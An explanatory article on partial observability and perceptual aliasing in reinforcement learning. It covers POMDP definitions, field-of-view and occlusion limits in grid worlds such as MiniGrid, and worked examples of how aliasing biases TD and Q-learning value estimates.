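# Partial observability and perceptual aliasing in reinforcement learning agents with limited fields of view

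## What does it mean for different situations to look the same to an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Much of its theory assumes that the agent's sensors provide everything relevant to the next decision, but real sensors seldom do. A camera shows only the part of a room it points at, a cupboard hides whatever is behind it, and two stretches of corridor can look the same. Partial observability means that the agent's current observation does not determine what situation it is in. Perceptual aliasing is a form of partial observability in which two or more different situations give the agent the same observation.

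*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) illustrates the problem with a robot that can see only forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. Suppose the robot is facing a bare wall, with the charger a metre behind it in one situation and empty floor behind it in the other. The camera image is the same in both, so a robot that chooses its action from the image alone has to do the same thing in both, and will be wrong in one of them. A sharper camera would not help, because the charger is outside its field of view.

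### The decision problem with nothing hidden

The standard model of a decision task, the Markov decision process (MDP), describes the easy case in which the agent sees the state. A state is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next. For Chrisman's robot, it would include the robot's position and heading, the charger's location, and the battery's remaining charge. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

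The "Markov" in the name refers to a property of the state. The present state and action predict the next state as well as the whole past would:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0, a_0)$$

and the same holds for the reward. This is a demand on the description more than on the world. If something that happened ten steps ago still makes a difference, then a proper state has to include it.

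The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example of discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and about 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight reason to reach rewards sooner. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. The Q-function is the expected return from taking a given action in a state, $Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best possible policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

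Usually the agent knows neither $T$ nor $R$ and must estimate values from experience. Monte Carlo learning is the patient way to do it. The agent plays an episode to the end, adds up the discounted rewards it really received, and moves its estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards that total:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,]$$

Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. After a single step the agent takes the reward it has just received, adds its own current estimate for the next state, and uses the sum as the target:

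$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

Updating one estimate from another in this way is bootstrapping. It saves a great deal of experience, since a Monte Carlo return adds up many random rewards and so varies a lot from one episode to the next. Q-learning, the best-known temporal-difference method, applies the same idea to actions:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

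Q-learning provably converges to the best policy if the agent keeps its estimates in a table with one row per state, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and decreases the learning rate $\eta$ suitably. A bootstrapped update also reads the row for the next state, so its accuracy depends on how well that row matches the state the agent has actually reached.

### From states to observations

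A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the MDP by giving the agent observations instead of the state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) defines it as a tuple $\langle S, A, \Omega, T, O, R \rangle$. It adds $\Omega$, the set of possible observations, and $O(s',a,o)$, the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ when action $a$ has brought the world into state $s'$. Transitions and rewards still depend on the state, as in an MDP. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state.

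*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simplified observation function that maps each state to an observation, and pairs it with a policy that maps observations directly to actions, on the grounds that agents typically have to work from partial, high-dimensional input such as images. An observation can leave out part of the state even when the sensor covers the whole scene. A single frame of a video game may show every object on the screen but not which way the ball is moving, so agents trained on Atari games often take several consecutive frames as input.

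Once the agent works from observations, the Markov property fails. Write $h_t$ for the history, meaning all the agent's observations and actions up to time $t$. The probability of the next observation is

$$\Pr(o_{t+1} = o \mid h_t, a) = \sum_{s'} O(s',a,o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,\Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

The history enters through the last factor, the probability of each state given everything so far. An ideal agent would track this probability. Two histories that end in the same observation can give it very different values.

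Chrisman's robot sees the same image of the bare wall whether it has just turned around from facing the charger or from facing empty floor. If it then reverses, it meets the charger with probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Someone who recorded only images would estimate a probability in between, such as 0.7 if the robot came from the charger on 70 per cent of its visits to the wall. That figure depends on the robot's policy, so it shifts whenever the policy changes. A learner that treats observations as states is therefore estimating quantities that change as it learns, which is one cause of the failures that aliasing produces in ordinary learning algorithms.

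### Two definitions of perceptual aliasing

Whitehead and Ballard (1990) introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* for the confusion of world states in an agent's internal representation. They regarded this confusion as an unavoidable consequence of letting the agent direct its own sensors. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) formalized the idea in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. The agent's internal state is $x = P(s,c)$, where $s$ is the world state and $c$ is the configuration of its sensors. One internal state may therefore represent several world states, and one world state may produce several internal states depending on where the agent is looking.

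Their test bed was a simulated pile of coloured blocks. The agent perceives it through two markers, pointers that it can place on a block to read off features such as colour and the height of the stack above. Its whole observation is 20 bits: 14 for the marked objects, 2 for how the markers line up, and 4 for general facts such as whether any red is in the scene. Two different piles yield the same 20 bits if the markers rest on similar parts of them. The agent can also get two different strings from one unchanged pile by moving a marker. With a fixed forward camera, a robot faces only the first case, in which many states give the same observation, and this is what most later writers mean by perceptual aliasing.

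Chrisman defines aliasing more narrowly, as occurring when situations that the agent cannot tell apart by immediate perception "require different responses from the system". Situations that look alike but call for the same action do not count. Spaan follows him. McCallum, in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, stays closer to the original sense and uses "perceptual aliasing" for any mapping from states to sensations that is not one-to-one. He uses a separate term, "the hidden state problem", for cases where the agent's representation violates the Markov property in ways that affect its actions or their value.

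The two definitions disagree on a small example from Whitehead and Ballard's article. Eight states lie in a row, and reaching the last one, the goal, gives a reward of 5000. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the value of a state falls by a fifth for every further step from the goal. The sensors give the third and sixth states the same internal state. The right move in both is to go right, so there is no aliasing under Chrisman's definition. Yet the third state is five steps from the goal and has a value of 2048, while the sixth is two steps away and has a value of 4000. The two states share a single table entry, which settles between these values and is wrong for both. This would not affect a hand-written policy, but an agent that learns by bootstrapping copies the wrong value into its estimates for the neighbouring states.

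So the narrow definition fits the question of which action to take, but the broad one is needed to explain how the agent learns. Under the broad definition, perceptual aliasing occurs whenever two or more different states give the agent the same observation. This also separates whether aliasing occurs from whether it does harm, which depends on the task.

### Aliasing is not sensor noise

Spaan traces partial observability to two sources. Either several states give the same reading, or the sensor is noisy and one state can give different readings. Both leave the agent unsure of the state after a single observation, and his two-state example shows that they are different problems. A noisy sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time has

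$$O(s_1,o_1)=0.8,\quad O(s_1,o_2)=0.2,\quad O(s_2,o_1)=0.2,\quad O(s_2,o_2)=0.8$$

A sensor for which the two states are fully aliased has

$$O(s_1,o_1)=1,\quad O(s_1,o_2)=0,\quad O(s_2,o_1)=1,\quad O(s_2,o_2)=0$$

Suppose the two states are equally likely at first, the state does not change, and the agent looks repeatedly. With the noisy sensor, one reading of $o_1$ raises the probability of $s_1$ from 0.5 to 0.8. A second raises it to about 0.94 and a third to about 0.985, provided the errors are independent. The aliased sensor returns $o_1$ without error in both states, so the probability of $s_1$ stays at 0.5 however many times the agent looks. Repeated readings can therefore average out noise, but resolving aliasing requires other information, such as a view from another position or something the agent saw earlier.

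Murphy also distinguishes noise from aliasing. An agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and noise may corrupt even that view. His example of aliasing is an image of a door, which could belong to many places in a building, each perhaps calling for a different action. In practice, the distinction can be unclear. Spaan's example of noise is a face-recognition program that sometimes reports person A when it is looking at person B. If A and B look much alike, the program will probably make the same mistake on every frame, so looking again helps as little as it does with the door.

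### When it helps to merge situations

Perceptual aliasing can help an agent, because most differences between states do not matter. Whitehead and Ballard wrote that it "can be a blessing or a curse", and their blocks task shows how large the benefit can be. A conventional description names every block and records its position, and the number of such descriptions grows at least as fast as the factorial of the number of blocks. Twenty blocks can form more than two quintillion different towers, but the agent's twenty-bit input can take only about a million values. Each input therefore corresponds to trillions of arrangements on average, which makes learning feasible. If the task is to pick up a green block, what the agent learns about a green block with one block on top of it applies to every pile that contains such a block, whatever the rest of the pile looks like.

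Whitehead and Ballard also worked out when such merging is safe. They call an internal state consistent if the same action is optimal in every world state it represents and has the same optimal value in all of them. The third and sixth states in the row of eight meet the first condition but not the second. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) applies much the same criterion to neural networks. It describes agents that learn from reward while a small hidden machine moves from state to state, and measures how much of the machine's state can be recovered from the agents' memory. Part of the analysis merges machine states that have the same optimal value and the same set of optimal actions, however many steps remain, and then scores the memory again. This is a fairer test of agents trained on reward, since reward alone gives them little reason to distinguish such states.

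Whether an agent can safely treat two situations as the same can change with the task, even when its sensors don't. The blocks agent has two markers, and Whitehead and Ballard concede that it cannot solve a problem in which one decision depends on three separate blocks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks in learned models of an environment, notes that reward and safety may require a representation to preserve different information. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed can treat two corridors of equal length as the same without losing reward, but doing so is dangerous if one has a wet floor and the robot must not slip.

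Two situations can safely look the same to an agent at one moment and still need to be kept separate in its memory. Suppose a sign tells the robot whether to turn left or right at the end of a long, featureless corridor. Halfway along, the left-turn and right-turn cases look the same, require the same action (drive on) and have the same value, so the view in the corridor passes Whitehead and Ballard's test. But an agent whose memory no longer distinguishes the two cases at that point won't know which way to turn at the junction. *Towards Safe World Models* calls this kind of failure state aliasing, meaning that the agent's internal state no longer separates situations that differ. The cause may be an uninformative observation, or a model that compresses away the critical feature or fails to integrate the history correctly. Even a robot with cameras on every side can fail this way if its network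 discards the information from the sign.

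## How do a narrow field of view and occlusion hide the state?

Most agents see only a limited distance in a limited direction, and they cannot see through walls. They also see one moment at a time, so they miss how fast things are moving and what has happened since they looked away. Each limit hides a different part of the state, which the agent has to recover in a different way.

### Limited range

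The simplest limit on what an agent can see is range. Cognitive AI Systems' *Key Concepts* documents a grid world in which several agents walk to their targets without hitting obstacles or each other. Each agent sees only the cells within a radius $R$, a square window $2R+1$ cells wide. At the default radius of 5, the window is 11 by 11, and the rest of the map is hidden. Two places with matching surroundings inside the window look the same unless the target lies in a different direction, which the observation encodes in another layer.

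A straight corridor shows how slowly extra range reduces aliasing. Suppose the corridor is 20 cells long with a wall at each end, and the agent sees $r$ cells each way along it, always with west on the left. From the $r$ cells nearest the west wall, the agent sees that wall, at a different distance from each cell. The same goes for the east wall. From the remaining $20-2r$ cells it sees only empty corridor. That makes $2r+1$ distinct observations:

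| Reach $r$ | Distinct observations | Cells that all look like empty corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 9 | 19 | 2 |

Increasing the reach from 1 to 3 lets the agent identify only four more cells. The cells don't all look different until the reach is 10, when the window is wider than the corridor.

### Limited angle and blocked lines of sight

*Jelly Bean World* (2020), a simulated grid world for testing agents that go on learning indefinitely, has a setting for the angle the agent can see. The simulator treats each cell as a disc of radius ½ and projects it onto a circle of radius 1 around the agent. The projection is an arc $\theta$, the part of the agent's horizon that the cell takes up. The field of view is another arc, $\theta_{\text{fov}}$, centred on the direction the agent faces. If the cell's real colour is $\hat{c}$, the agent sees

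$$c = \hat{c} \cdot \frac{|\theta_{\text{fov}} \cap \theta|}{|\theta|}$$

A cell fully inside the field of view keeps its colour, one fully outside turns black, and one on the edge dims in proportion to how much of it is outside. This dimming adds a small ambiguity, because a bright cell half in view can look the same as a darker cell fully in view.

An agent can make up for a narrow field of view by turning, but this takes time. With a 90-degree view, it needs four headings to cover the full circle, and by the fourth, its first image is three turns old.

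Turning does not let the agent see behind an object. *Jelly Bean World* handles occlusion with the same projection. Each object in view covers an arc and dims the cells behind it by an amount that depends on the object's type. A disc whose centre is $d$ cells away spans an angle of $2\arcsin(1/2d)$, which is 60 degrees for an object in the next cell and about 11 degrees for one five cells away. At a distance of ten cells, an opaque object in the next cell therefore hides a strip more than eleven cells wide, while the same object five cells away hides a strip only about two cells wide. The agent can see much of the hidden area by backing away or stepping to one side, whereas a longer range would only show it more of the scene on either side of the obstacle.

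### How MiniGrid computes its view

MiniGrid, a widely used library of small grid worlds, combines all three limits. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) define its environments as POMDPs in *Minigrid & Miniworld*. Each world is a rectangle of tiles that are either empty or hold an object such as a wall, door, key or goal. The agent can turn left or right, step forward, pick up and put down objects, and open doors.

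*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write simulators of such worlds and gives the agent's view as code. The program cuts out a 7-by-7 square of tiles that starts at the agent's own tile and extends six tiles ahead and three to each side. It then rotates the square to match the agent's heading, so that "ahead" is always the same direction in the image. Where the square extends past the edge of the world, the program fills in wall.

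MiniGrid next handles occlusion by computing a visibility mask, a true-or-false value for each tile in the square. The agent cannot see through walls or closed doors, as *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) explains, so the mask hides the tiles behind them. In the Farama Foundation's official MiniGrid code, *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, the final step uses this mask to encode the view as three numbers per tile: the object's type, colour and state, such as whether a door is open. This gives an array of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. Hidden tiles have type code 0, which differs from the code for an empty tile, so the agent can tell which parts of its view are missing, but not what is there.

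One of the library's lava-crossing tasks takes place on an 11 by 11 grid, so the view covers at most 49 of its 121 tiles. Walls reduce this further. In a corridor one tile wide, the agent sees 21 tiles, seven of corridor and 14 of wall, and the walls hide the other 28. An unbroken wall across the view directly in front of the agent hides 35 tiles, so the agent sees the same thing whatever room is behind it. A closed door has the same effect until the agent opens it.

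In the 20-cell corridor, an agent that faces east with this view sees the end wall from the last six cells and only corridor from the other 14. It therefore gets seven distinct observations, the same number as an agent that sees three cells both ways. Researchers can narrow the view without changing the task by using a wrapper, code that changes what an environment gives the agent, to set the view to any odd width from 3 upwards.

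### A view that turns with the agent

Because MiniGrid rotates the view with the agent, the image doesn't show which direction the agent is facing. If the view in the corridor example also turns with the agent, and reaches three cells forward and three back, the state must include the heading, so the 20 cells and two directions give 40 states. An agent in cell 3 (counting from the west) facing east sees a wall three cells behind it, and so does an agent in cell 18 facing west. In general, the view from cell $i$ facing east is the same as the view from cell $21-i$ facing west. The 40 states produce only seven observations. Six of these come from two states each, and the seventh, an empty corridor, comes from 28.

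More range does not remove this ambiguity. A reach of 10 gave every cell its own observation when west was always on the left, but when the view turns with the agent, each observation still comes from two states. Moving does not remove it either, because the corridor looks the same after a half-turn, so the two states keep producing identical views whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent walks forward until it meets a wall. It now knows it is at an end of the corridor, but it could be in cell 20 facing east or in cell 1 facing west. If it turns round and takes five steps, it knows it is in the sixth cell from one end, but not which end.

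With one compass reading, the agent can work out which end it has reached. If it was facing east when it met the wall, it is in cell 20, and from then on it can track its position by counting steps and turns. It still has to walk to the wall, because knowing that it faces east does not let it tell the 14 middle cells apart. A landmark at one end, such as a red door, could replace the compass.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues list three parts in MiniGrid's default observation: the image, the agent's heading as a whole number, and a written instruction such as "go to the red ball". The observation leaves out the agent's position, which EnvPool, a software package that also runs MiniGrid tasks, provides separately as side information. One of the official MiniGrid wrappers keeps only the image. An agent trained with that wrapper doesn't observe its heading, so in a building with symmetrical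 rooms it has a harder problem than an agent trained on the default observation, although both see the same 7 by 7 square.

### What one moment leaves out

Even a wide, unobstructed view shows only one moment. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) discusses simulated robots whose full state consists of the positions and velocities of their joints. Some tests hide the velocities. An agent can recover these from its last few observations, as it can with the ball in an Atari game, because velocity is the change in position over time. Other tests show only the velocities, which is harder. The agent has to add up every velocity since the start, so an error at any step stays in the total, and the total gives only how far the joint has moved from a starting position that the agent may not know.

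Objects that leave the view cause a different problem, because the agent has to remember them and they may move while out of sight. The Farama Foundation's *Memory* documents a MiniGrid task much like the corridor with the sign, in which the agent sees an object in a small room and has to go to the matching one where a hallway later splits. The agent only needs to remember which object it saw, so a correct memory stays correct. In MiniGrid's Dynamic Obstacles task, which *RIDE* (2020) describes, the agent has to reach a fixed goal while avoiding moving obstacles, so an accurate memory of their positions goes out of date. In the official code's example, walking into an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1.

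Even a perfect memory of where an obstacle was last seen becomes less useful with each step the obstacle stays out of view. Suppose the obstacle can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right at each step. One step after the agent loses sight of it, the obstacle could be in any of 5 cells. After three steps it could be in any of 25, and after $k$ steps in any of $2k^2+2k+1$, if nothing blocks its path. To narrow down the location, the agent needs to know something about how the obstacle tends to move, or to see it again.

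### Eight forms of partial observability

Tao and colleagues list eight common forms of partial observability in reinforcement learning. They group environments by what makes the state uncertain rather than by how an agent might cope. One environment can have several forms, and they do not consider the list complete. The last column of the table shows which forms come from the field of view.

| Form | Example | From the field of view? |
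|---|---|---|
| Noisy state features | Balancing a pole on a cart with random errors in the readings | No |
| Visual occlusion | Finding a way through a maze whose walls block the view | Yes |
| Object uncertainty and tracking | Enemies that leave the screen in the survival game Crafter | Partly |
| Spatial uncertainty | Working out one's own position in a first-person maze | Yes |
| Moment features | A simulated robot whose joint velocities are missing | No |
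| Unknown opposition | A game against an opponent whose strategy the agent does not know | No |
| Episode nonstationarity | Mazes whose start and goal change, or games with randomly generated levels | Partly |
| Needle in a haystack | Repeating a shuffled deck of 52 cards in reverse order | No |

Tao and colleagues define visual occlusion to include both things that are too far away to see and things hidden behind other things. These call for different responses, because an agent can walk straight ahead to see something distant but may have to go around a wall to see what is behind it. A narrow view also causes spatial uncertainty. An agent with a map of the whole maze and its own position marked on it would not face occlusion or spatial uncertainty.

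In the two mixed cases, whether a wider view would reveal the hidden state depends on the example. Crafter's enemies are hidden because they are off screen, and a larger screen would show them. In RockSample, another of Tao and colleagues' examples of object uncertainty, the agent would have to test rocks with an unreliable sensor to find out which are worth collecting even if it could see every rock. When a maze's goal moves between episodes, an agent that sees the whole maze can find the new goal immediately, while one with a narrow view has to search. Tao and colleagues use such mazes with a view limited to the 3 by 2 tiles in front of the agent, and they class them under both spatial uncertainty and episode nonstationarity.

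The differences matter for judging algorithms, which is what the list is for. Tao and colleagues complain that researchers mostly test on added noise and missing features. On about half of the robot tasks with missing features, an agent needs only a few recent observations to recover the state. An agent that does well on those tasks may still get lost in a maze, where the useful sighting might have been a hundred steps ago.

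### Seeing everything in an unfamiliar environment

An agent can face a POMDP even when its view covers the whole scene. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the zoos where it trained, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. But if it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, looking through the windows would be better. The robot faces a POMDP because it doesn't know how to read the new map, even though the map contains all the information it needs.

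Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as the epistemic POMDP, "epistemic" meaning that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Given its training data $\mathcal{D}$, the agent can assign a probability $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$ to each MDP $\mathcal{M}$ that might be the real environment. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins by drawing one MDP from this distribution, which then stays the same until the episode ends. The state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s_t)$ and the observation is $s_t$ alone. Two pairs with the same $s_t$ and different MDPs give the same observation, so this counts as perceptual aliasing in the broad sense. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, if the agent's prior beliefs are correct, a policy's return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the unfamiliar environment:

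$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\,\right]$$

The best policy for the POMDP is therefore the one that generalizes best. It may include actions that are not the best choice in any of the possible environments. Looking through the windows is one such action, because an agent that knew which zoo it was in would go straight to the otters.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode, and a wrong one costs a point and lets the agent try again with the same picture. Since the picture determines the label, the game is an MDP, and the best policy always gives the same answer to the same picture. A standard deep version of Q-learning learned such a policy, so on new pictures it was either right at once or repeated the same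 mistake. After a mistake, one simple variant guessed at random and another worked down the list of labels. Both did as well as Q-learning on the training pictures and better on new ones.

Suppose an agent must keep guessing what a new picture shows until it is right, and it thinks the picture has an 80 per cent chance of being a shirt and a 20 per cent chance of being a coat. If it always guesses "shirt", it will never be right in a fifth of cases. If it remembers its last guess and switches, it makes 0.2 mistakes on average. An agent without memory has to randomize, and Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. It therefore guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and "coat" one-third, and makes 0.8 mistakes on average.

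They also built an algorithm, LEEP, that approximates the epistemic POMDP. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for disagreeing with a combined policy. They compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, on four games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels at random. After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below an untrained policy's, while LEEP's did not. Some of the gain came from combining several policies, since four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less. LEEP is a rough approximation because it represents all the possible environments with only four samples. Its policies also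 have no memory, so it can hedge between those environments but cannot rule any out as an episode goes on.

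## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning go wrong when states look alike?

An agent can learn to act wrongly because two states look alike, even if the same action is best in both. This happens in Whitehead and Ballard's chain, the row of eight states whose third and sixth look the same. Call the states $s_0$ to $s_6$, followed by the goal $g$, and let $x$ be the observation that $s_2$ and $s_5$ share. The agent can step left or right, the only reward is 5000 for entering $g$, and $\gamma$ is again 0.8.

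The best policy is to go right everywhere, which requires no memory. But an agent that learns by one-step bootstrapping abandons this policy even if it starts with it. Aliasing therefore does harm here that Chrisman's narrower definition doesn't cover.

### Estimating the value of the shared observation

Suppose the agent begins each trip at $s_0$, always goes right, and only estimates values. It sees $x$ twice per trip. After the visit in $s_5$ it lands in $s_6$, which has a value of 5000, so the bootstrapped target is $0.8 \times 5000 = 4000$. After the visit in $s_2$ it lands in $s_3$, so the target is $0.8\,V(s_3)$. The shared table entry settles at the average of the two:

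$$V(x) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0.8\,V(s_3) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.8\,V(s_6)$$

From $s_3$ the agent goes to $s_4$ and then sees $x$ again, so $V(s_4) = 0.8\,V(x)$ and $V(s_3) = 0.8\,V(s_4) = 0.64\,V(x)$. Substituting gives

$$V(x) = 0.256\,V(x) + 2000, \qquad V(x) = \frac{2000}{0.744} \approx 2688$$

Monte Carlo learning averages the returns that followed the two visits, 2048 from $s_2$ and 4000 from $s_5$, and arrives at 3024. Whitehead and Ballard state only that the shared value must lie between the two true ones, but the chain is simple enough to work out every entry:

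| State | True value | One-step bootstrapping | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 1311 | 1720 | 1311 |
| $s_1$ | 1638 | 2151 | 1638 |
| $s_2$ (seen as $x$) | 2048 | 2688 | 3024 |
| $s_3$ | 2560 | 1720 | 2560 |
| $s_4$ | 3200 | 2151 | 3200 |
| $s_5$ (seen as $x$) | 4000 | 2688 | 3024 |
| $s_6$ | 5000 | 5000 | 5000 |

Both methods are wrong about $x$, because no single number can be right for it. Monte Carlo learning gets only $x$ wrong, but bootstrapping also gives wrong values to states that the agent's sensors identify perfectly. Bootstrapping's values for $s_3$ and $s_4$ are a third too low, and those for $s_0$ and $s_1$ are nearly a third too high. An agent can use the gap between the two estimates, 2688 and 3024, to detect that its observations are ambiguous.

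### The false peak

The true values rise at every step toward the goal, but the bootstrapped estimates rise to 2688 at $s_2$, drop to 1720 at $s_3$, and then start to rise again. Whitehead and Ballard call this an "aberrational maximum", a peak in the estimates that is absent from the true values.

The peak does its damage at $s_3$. Suppose the agent occasionally tries a random action and so finds out where stepping left leads. One-step bootstrapping then gives

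$$Q(s_3,\text{left}) = 0.8\,V(x) \approx 2150, \qquad Q(s_3,\text{right}) = 0.8\,V(s_4) \approx 1720$$

so the agent turns back. A Monte Carlo learner that steps left from $s_3$ and then goes right as usual receives a return of only $0.8 \times 2048 \approx 1638$, against 2560 if it goes right immediately. It keeps going right.

More experience does not correct the bootstrapped comparison. Because $s_4$ is one step before $x$, its value settles at $0.8\,V(x)$ whatever $V(x)$ is. From $s_3$, going left reaches $x$ in one step and going right reaches it in two, so left looks better by a factor of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ for any positive $V(x)$. The comparison is wrong because it uses the same value $V(x)$ for both destinations, although going right brings the agent to $s_5$, two steps from the goal, and going left brings it to $s_2$, five steps away.

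### Why the policy oscillates

Once the agent turns back at $s_3$, it moves between $s_2$ and $s_3$ and reaches the goal only by a random move. Every visit to $x$ is now a visit to $s_2$, with target $0.8\,V(s_3) = 0.64\,V(x)$, so each update lowers $V(x)$, the estimate that made the agent turn back. The value of $s_4$ stays near 2151 because the agent is not visiting it. $V(x)$ soon falls below that, so going right from $s_3$ looks better again, and the agent walks on through $s_4$ and $s_5$ to the goal.

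That trip includes an update of $x$ from $s_5$, with a target of 4000. After enough such trips $V(x)$ rises, the false peak returns and the agent turns back again. Whitehead and Ballard conclude that the system moves from policy to policy without settling on one. The best policy is unstable, in that an agent that starts with it moves away from it.

### Where TD(0) and Q-learning converge

The oscillation comes from the agent changing its policy while it learns. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) studied agents that keep their policy fixed and treat each observation as if it were a state. They considered POMDPs with finitely many states, which the agent keeps revisiting in stable long-run proportions. Let $P^\pi(s \mid o)$ be the long-run probability, under policy $\pi$, that the world is in state $s$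 when the agent observes $o$. Let $P^\pi(s,o')$ be the probability that the next observation after state $s$ is $o'$, and $R^\pi(s)$ the expected immediate reward in $s$.

They proved that TD(0), the one-step temporal-difference rule, converges with probability one to the solution of

$$V(o) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid o)\Big[R^\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P^\pi(s,o')\,V(o')\Big]$$

provided the learning rates meet the usual conditions and never increase. In the chain, $P^\pi(s_2 \mid x)$ and $P^\pi(s_5 \mid x)$ are both one half, and the equation for $x$ is the one that gave 2688.

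This generally differs from the value Singh and colleagues consider right for an observation, which is the average of the true values of the states that produce it, weighted by the same probabilities. In the chain, that average is 3024. They illustrate the difference with two observations that both lead to a third with no immediate reward. After the first, a payoff of 2 always follows one step later, and after the second it does not. TD(0) gives them the same value because it bases both on the value of the shared third observation. Monte Carlo learning finds the right values in tasks that end at a goal.

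*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives an example using a version of a standard test problem. An agent stands in front of one of two doors, which it can tell apart. One leads to a treasure and the other to a tiger, but the agent sees only darkness in either room. With one-step bootstrapping, an agent that always enters learns the same value for both doors, $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$, because both lead to the same observation, "dark". The paper calls the distance between such an estimate and the true value the aliasing bias.

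For Q-learning, Singh and colleagues assumed that the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability in every state. The estimates then converge to the solution of

$$Q(o,a) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid o,a)\Big[R^a(s) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P^a(s,o') \max_{a'} Q(o',a')\Big]$$

where $R^a$ and $P^a$ are the reward and the next-observation probabilities for action $a$.

### Why the answer depends on the policy followed during learning

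In an MDP, Q-learning finds the same optimal values whatever policy the agent follows while learning, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm for POMDPs can keep this advantage. The weights $P^\pi(s \mid o,a)$ give the probability of each hidden state when the agent sees observation $o$ and takes action $a$, and they depend on the agent's policy. In an MDP, each observation has only one state behind it, so that state's weight is always 1.

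The chain shows the size of the effect. Let $w$ be the share of visits to $x$ that take place in $s_5$. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the action that looks best at $s_3$, which is to go left, so $V(s_3) = 0.8\,V(x)$ and

$$V(x) = 4000\,w + 0.64\,(1-w)\,V(x), \qquad V(x) = \frac{4000\,w}{0.36 + 0.64\,w}$$

An agent that spends most of its time near the start, with $w = 0.2$, learns a value of about 1639 for $x$, while one that spends most of its time near the goal, with $w = 0.8$, learns about 3670. With equal visits, the agent learns about 2941. This is higher than the 2688 for an agent that always goes right, because Q-learning's estimate assumes the agent will turn back. For every $w$ between 0 and 1, the policy that looks best includes turning back at $s_3$. So fixing the exploration policy ends the oscillation, but the agent converges to a policy that never reaches the goal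 from $s_0$.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, describe the limit of Q-learning as the solution of an artificial MDP. Its states are the agent's observations, or another summary of the past such as the last few observations. Its rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the hidden states, weighted by how often the exploration policy leads to each. In the chain's artificial MDP, stepping right from $x$ leads to $s_6$ with probability $w$ and to $s_3$ otherwise, regardless of how the agent arrived at $x$. Turning back at $s_3$ is the best move in this MDP because each return to $x$ gives the agent another chance of reaching $s_6$, next to the goal. In the real chain, an agent that returns to $x$ from $s_3$ is always in $s_2$.

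Sinha and colleagues prove convergence for a version of Q-learning with a regularizer, an added term that typically rewards the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. The learned policy then usually gives every action some probability, which on the chain would at least let the agent eventually leave the loop between $s_2$ and $s_3$.

### Which look-alike states are safe to merge

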